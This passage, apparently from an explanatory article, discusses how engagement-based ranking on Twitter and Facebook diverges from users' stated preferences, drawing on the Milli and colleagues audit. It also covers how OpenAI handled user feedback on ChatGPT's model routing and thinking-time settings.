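All these differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 26 outcomes. Most are small, and the difference for all tweets is tiny. Twitter's randomised experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. Judged by their behaviour, users preferred the algorithm's choices, but they said they liked those choices only slightly better overall, and liked the political ones less than the tweets they would have seen in chronological order.

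Suppose someone spends two minutes reading an insulting political tweet and then writes a furious reply. The algorithm counts both as signs of interest, but the person may tell a researcher that they don't want more tweets like it. Milli and colleagues argue that engagement captures automatic reactions that differ from what people choose on reflection. Collecting more clicks would not correct this error, because it skews the estimate of what people want in the same direction every time.

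The audit does not prove that a feed should follow people's stated preferences. People may be embarrassed to admit that they enjoy an argument, and the psychological studies of weighting show that answers depend on the question. When the researchers built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted, it was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But this was mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The third feed also had only about 20 tweets per person to select from, half of them chosen by the algorithm, so a real service might do better.

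The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated 20 tweets one by one, which is unlike scrolling. The audit also examined each feed at a single moment, so it could not show whether the algorithm changed anyone's preferences over time. If it did, scoring the feed by current engagement would treat the change as a success, which is the weakness of the real-time reward objective. Evidence for such a lasting change is weak. Milli and colleagues cite a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the platforms' ranking algorithms on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months.

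### How a change of mind reaches the system

In the experiments with changing preferences, the simulated user announces each change and the researcher checks whether the agent follows. Facebook's users had no comparable way to say that their preferences had changed. If someone had grown tired of political arguments in 2018 but still answered them, their replies continued to signal to the algorithm that they wanted more. If they left instead, the company would see a drop in daily users but not the reason for it.

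Facebook learned of the discontent through surveys in summer 2018, but its broader tests of a lower weight on political comments and shares came three years later. In the meantime, the company had other evidence, including daily use and total interactions, and its managers decided which measure should take priority.

ChatGPT's users got GPT-4o back much sooner, after a public outcry rather than through the router's training signals. A slider has since replaced automatic routing, and users can move it before a hard question to show that their priorities have changed. OpenAI still decides how much thinking each setting provides. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it shortened the default thinking time in January 2026 because users preferred faster responses, and shortened it again in February. It published no figures from the tests behind these decisions. The January update also mistakenly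 reduced thinking time in the Extended setting, so people who had explicitly asked for longer thinking got less than before for more than three weeks, until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February.
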